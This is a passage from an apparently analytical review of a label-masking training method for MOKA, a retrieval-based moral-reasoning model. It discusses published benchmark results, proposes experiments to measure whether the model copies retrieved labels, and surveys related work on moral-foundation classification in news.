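| Social Chemistry, morality | +0.6 | +2.5 | **−0.8** |
| Average of the other five | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.1 |

The gain of 1.9 points is the best evidence for Zhang and colleagues' explanation. Without masking, the foundation bank did worst on the news data, which could mean that the model was copying misleading labels. With masking, it scored 64.1, the highest of the task's 14 scores. But the same bank gained almost nothing on eMFD, where the model could have copied labels in the same way, and the morality bank got worse on the task that its labels match.

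The results for foundations look better if copying is defined more loosely. A model that reads "cheating" in the morality bank has already seen part of the answer "fairness/cheating", so that bank, like the bank of foundation labels, could encourage copying when the model predicts foundations. Together the two banks gained an average of about 1.3 points on each dataset, more than the other five did. However, both banks could also encourage copying when the model predicts virtues and vices, since the label "loyalty-betrayal" contains two of the ten possible answers, and both banks' scores fell on that task.

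Masking gave more consistent gains on tasks whose answers can't be copied from a label. One is identifying the trigger, which is a word in the article, and no bank has labels of that kind. Another is identifying who is affected by an event, where the answer is the name of a person or group. Masking raised F1 on that task with all seven banks, by 0.4 points on average. But it lowered the average F1 for identifying who acts by 0.2 points.

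Zhang and colleagues could reply that they want to prevent copying in pre-training, where every bank's labels are possible answers. A model that copies labels during pre-training may learn little from the scenarios, so preventing this could improve its reading in general. That would explain gains in trigger detection, but it would be odd for those gains to be more reliable than the gains in labelling morality, which is much closer to the pre-training task.

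There is also a simpler explanation. RLM gives the masked version a second moral label to predict for each input, and this extra training could improve the model even if it copied as much as before.

### What the comparison doesn't measure

The published results do not show how often MOKA gives a retrieved label as its answer. Zhang and colleagues also do not report how well either version labels new scenarios from the banks, where copying would be easiest to detect.

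A task score can't stand in for these measurements, because two models can have the same score and copy very different amounts. Suppose that most of the retrieved labels are right for 60 of 100 inputs and wrong for the other 40. These invented models both get 65 answers right:

| Model | Right when most labels are right | Right when most labels are wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies heavily on labels | 55 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 65 |
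| Relies less on labels | 45 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 65 |

Masking could turn the first model into the second, as Zhang and colleagues wanted, without changing the score. It could even lower the score, because copied labels are often right. So neither the falls nor the rises in the main table show whether their claim is true.

The published results also can't show what masking contributes to the complete system. Every version that combines the scenario banks with the memory of moral words used RLM, so there is no version without masking to compare them with. These include the versions with the highest scores on all four measures, such as 65.3 for foundations in the news data.

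The gain in trigger detection from masking may not carry over to the complete system. The average trigger score across the seven banks rose from 46.7 with scenarios alone to 47.3 when Zhang and colleagues added masking, then fell to 46.8 when they also added the word memory. Leaving one of the memory's training objectives out of pre-training raised it to 47.1. For virtues and vices, the word memory raised the average from 55.6 to 57.6, but a complete system without masking might have done even better.

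### A direct test of copying

A better test would use new scenarios from the same bank that MOKA retrieves from. All the retrieved labels would be possible answers, so researchers could test all seven banks. With the Norm Bank, they would have to keep grammatical variants together. They should then repeat the test after fine-tuning on news with the foundation bank, to check whether any benefit of masking lasts.

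The test needs three versions of MOKA: one without masking, one with masking, and a control that gets the extra training with no labels hidden. For each input, the control could also predict the label of a fourth, unrelated scenario while all three retrieved labels stay visible. If the control did as well as the masked version, the benefit would come from the extra training.

Each model takes one to three days to train, so five runs of each version would take about 15 to 45 days of processor time per bank. Researchers could then report how much the results vary between runs.

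**Inputs with misleading neighbours.** The most informative inputs are those where at least two retrieved labels agree on the same wrong answer. The researchers would count how often the model gives that answer, then remove the retrieved labels, keep the scenarios, and count again:

$$\text{copying effect}=P(\text{misleading answer}\mid\text{labels shown})-P(\text{misleading answer}\mid\text{labels removed})$$

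The second count matters because a model can make the same mistake without copying a label. If it gives the misleading answer for 50% of these inputs with the labels and 30% without them, the labels account for 20 of the 50 percentage points.

In the earlier example with neighbour agreement of 0.85, most of the retrieved labels were wrong for only 6% of inputs. To detect a fall in misleading answers from 60% to 50%, a study would need roughly 390 such inputs for each version. If agreement were 0.85, a tenth of the deontology bank would supply about 110, and a tenth of a Social Chemistry bank about 750.

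In a flipped-label test, the researchers would reverse one retrieved label at a time and check whether the answer follows it. As in the hospital example, the answer should follow only the labels of relevant scenarios, so people would need to decide beforehand which retrieved scenarios are relevant to the input. For "helping a friend spread fake news", the example about spreading a false rumour is relevant, but the one about moving house isn't.

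A model that copies indiscriminately might follow a flipped label in 70% of its answers when the labelled scenario is relevant and 65% when it is irrelevant. For a model that compares scenarios, the figures might be 70% and 10%. If both figures were 5%, the model would be ignoring the examples. Masking could also cause this, and the bank of examples would then serve no purpose.

**Irrelevant scenarios with the same labels.** Here the researchers would replace the retrieved scenarios with unrelated ones that have the same labels. For example, they could replace "helping a friend", labelled "morally good", with "watering a neighbour's plants", which is also good. Every example would still be correctly labelled, but comparing it with the input would no longer help.

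Suppose a model is right 70% of the time without examples, 85% with the retrieved examples, and 84% when the scenarios in those examples are replaced but their labels are kept. The labels alone would provide 14 of the 15 points that retrieval adds, which would be strong evidence of copying. If accuracy with the replaced scenarios were instead 70%, the model would have needed the original scenarios.

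Finally, the researchers would compare each version's answer on each input with that of a nearest-neighbour baseline, which copies the label of the closest example. A model that reads the scenarios should correct many of the baseline's mistakes and introduce few of its own.

The claim that masking prevents copying would make these predictions:

| Test | Result that supports the claim | Result that counts against it |
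|---|---|---|
| Misleading neighbours | Masking clearly reduces the copying effect | The effect is the same with and without masking |
| Flipped labels | $F_{\text{irr}}$ falls and $F_{\text{rel}}$ stays high | $F_{\text{irr}}$ doesn't fall, or both fall together |
| Irrelevant scenarios | Only the unmasked version keeps most of its gain from retrieval | Both versions keep most of it |
| Nearest-neighbour baseline | The masked version corrects more of the baseline's mistakes | Both versions repeat the same mistakes |

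The control also has to copy labels more than the masked version does, or the improvement could have come from extra training. The unmasked version has to copy a lot too. If it already responds mainly to relevant examples, Zhang and colleagues would be wrong that MOKA needs masking to avoid copying, even if masking is useful for another reason.

I think the test with flipped labels would be the most useful, because it distinguishes a model that compares scenarios from one that has stopped using the bank. The test with irrelevant scenarios would be the easiest to run, since it needs no new human judgements.

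### Replications and later uses

Searches of preprints for RLM by name found no replication and no later system that uses the method, but they could have missed work that uses the same idea under a different name. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which studies moralising language across several kinds of text, cites MOKA.

Researchers on related tasks have often trained models directly on labelled text. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) describes a Llama-3-8B classifier that finds morally loaded words in news, a task close to trigger detection. The researchers trained it on EMONA, a dataset of 400 articles in which annotators marked about 9,600 moral events. They gave it one sentence at a time, which worked better than giving it the whole article or first searching for sentences with moral content.

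For moral foundations, the baselines in *Less Is Moral* (2026) include MFormer, which has a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of the five foundations, and a language model fine-tuned to write the labels directly from the text.

In *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) created a benchmark from 2,865 news articles for identifying which values each person or organisation expresses or violates. They tested models with prompts alone and also fine-tuned open models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Fine-tuning consistently improved the open models.

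A model trained directly on labelled text has no retrieved labels to copy, so these results don't show whether masking works. Developers can still compare masking with direct training. If direct training on more labelled news worked as well as retrieval, developers would have less reason to use a scenario bank for this task, though a bank would still be easier to edit.

The repository that Zhang and colleagues had made public by April 2024 didn't list the scenario banks or the training code. Anyone replicating RLM from it would have had to draw new samples from Delphi's Norm Bank and fill in the missing details of the masking loss. If the replication then showed no gain in trigger detection, it would be hard to tell whether the original gain was due to chance or the new version of RLM differed from the first.
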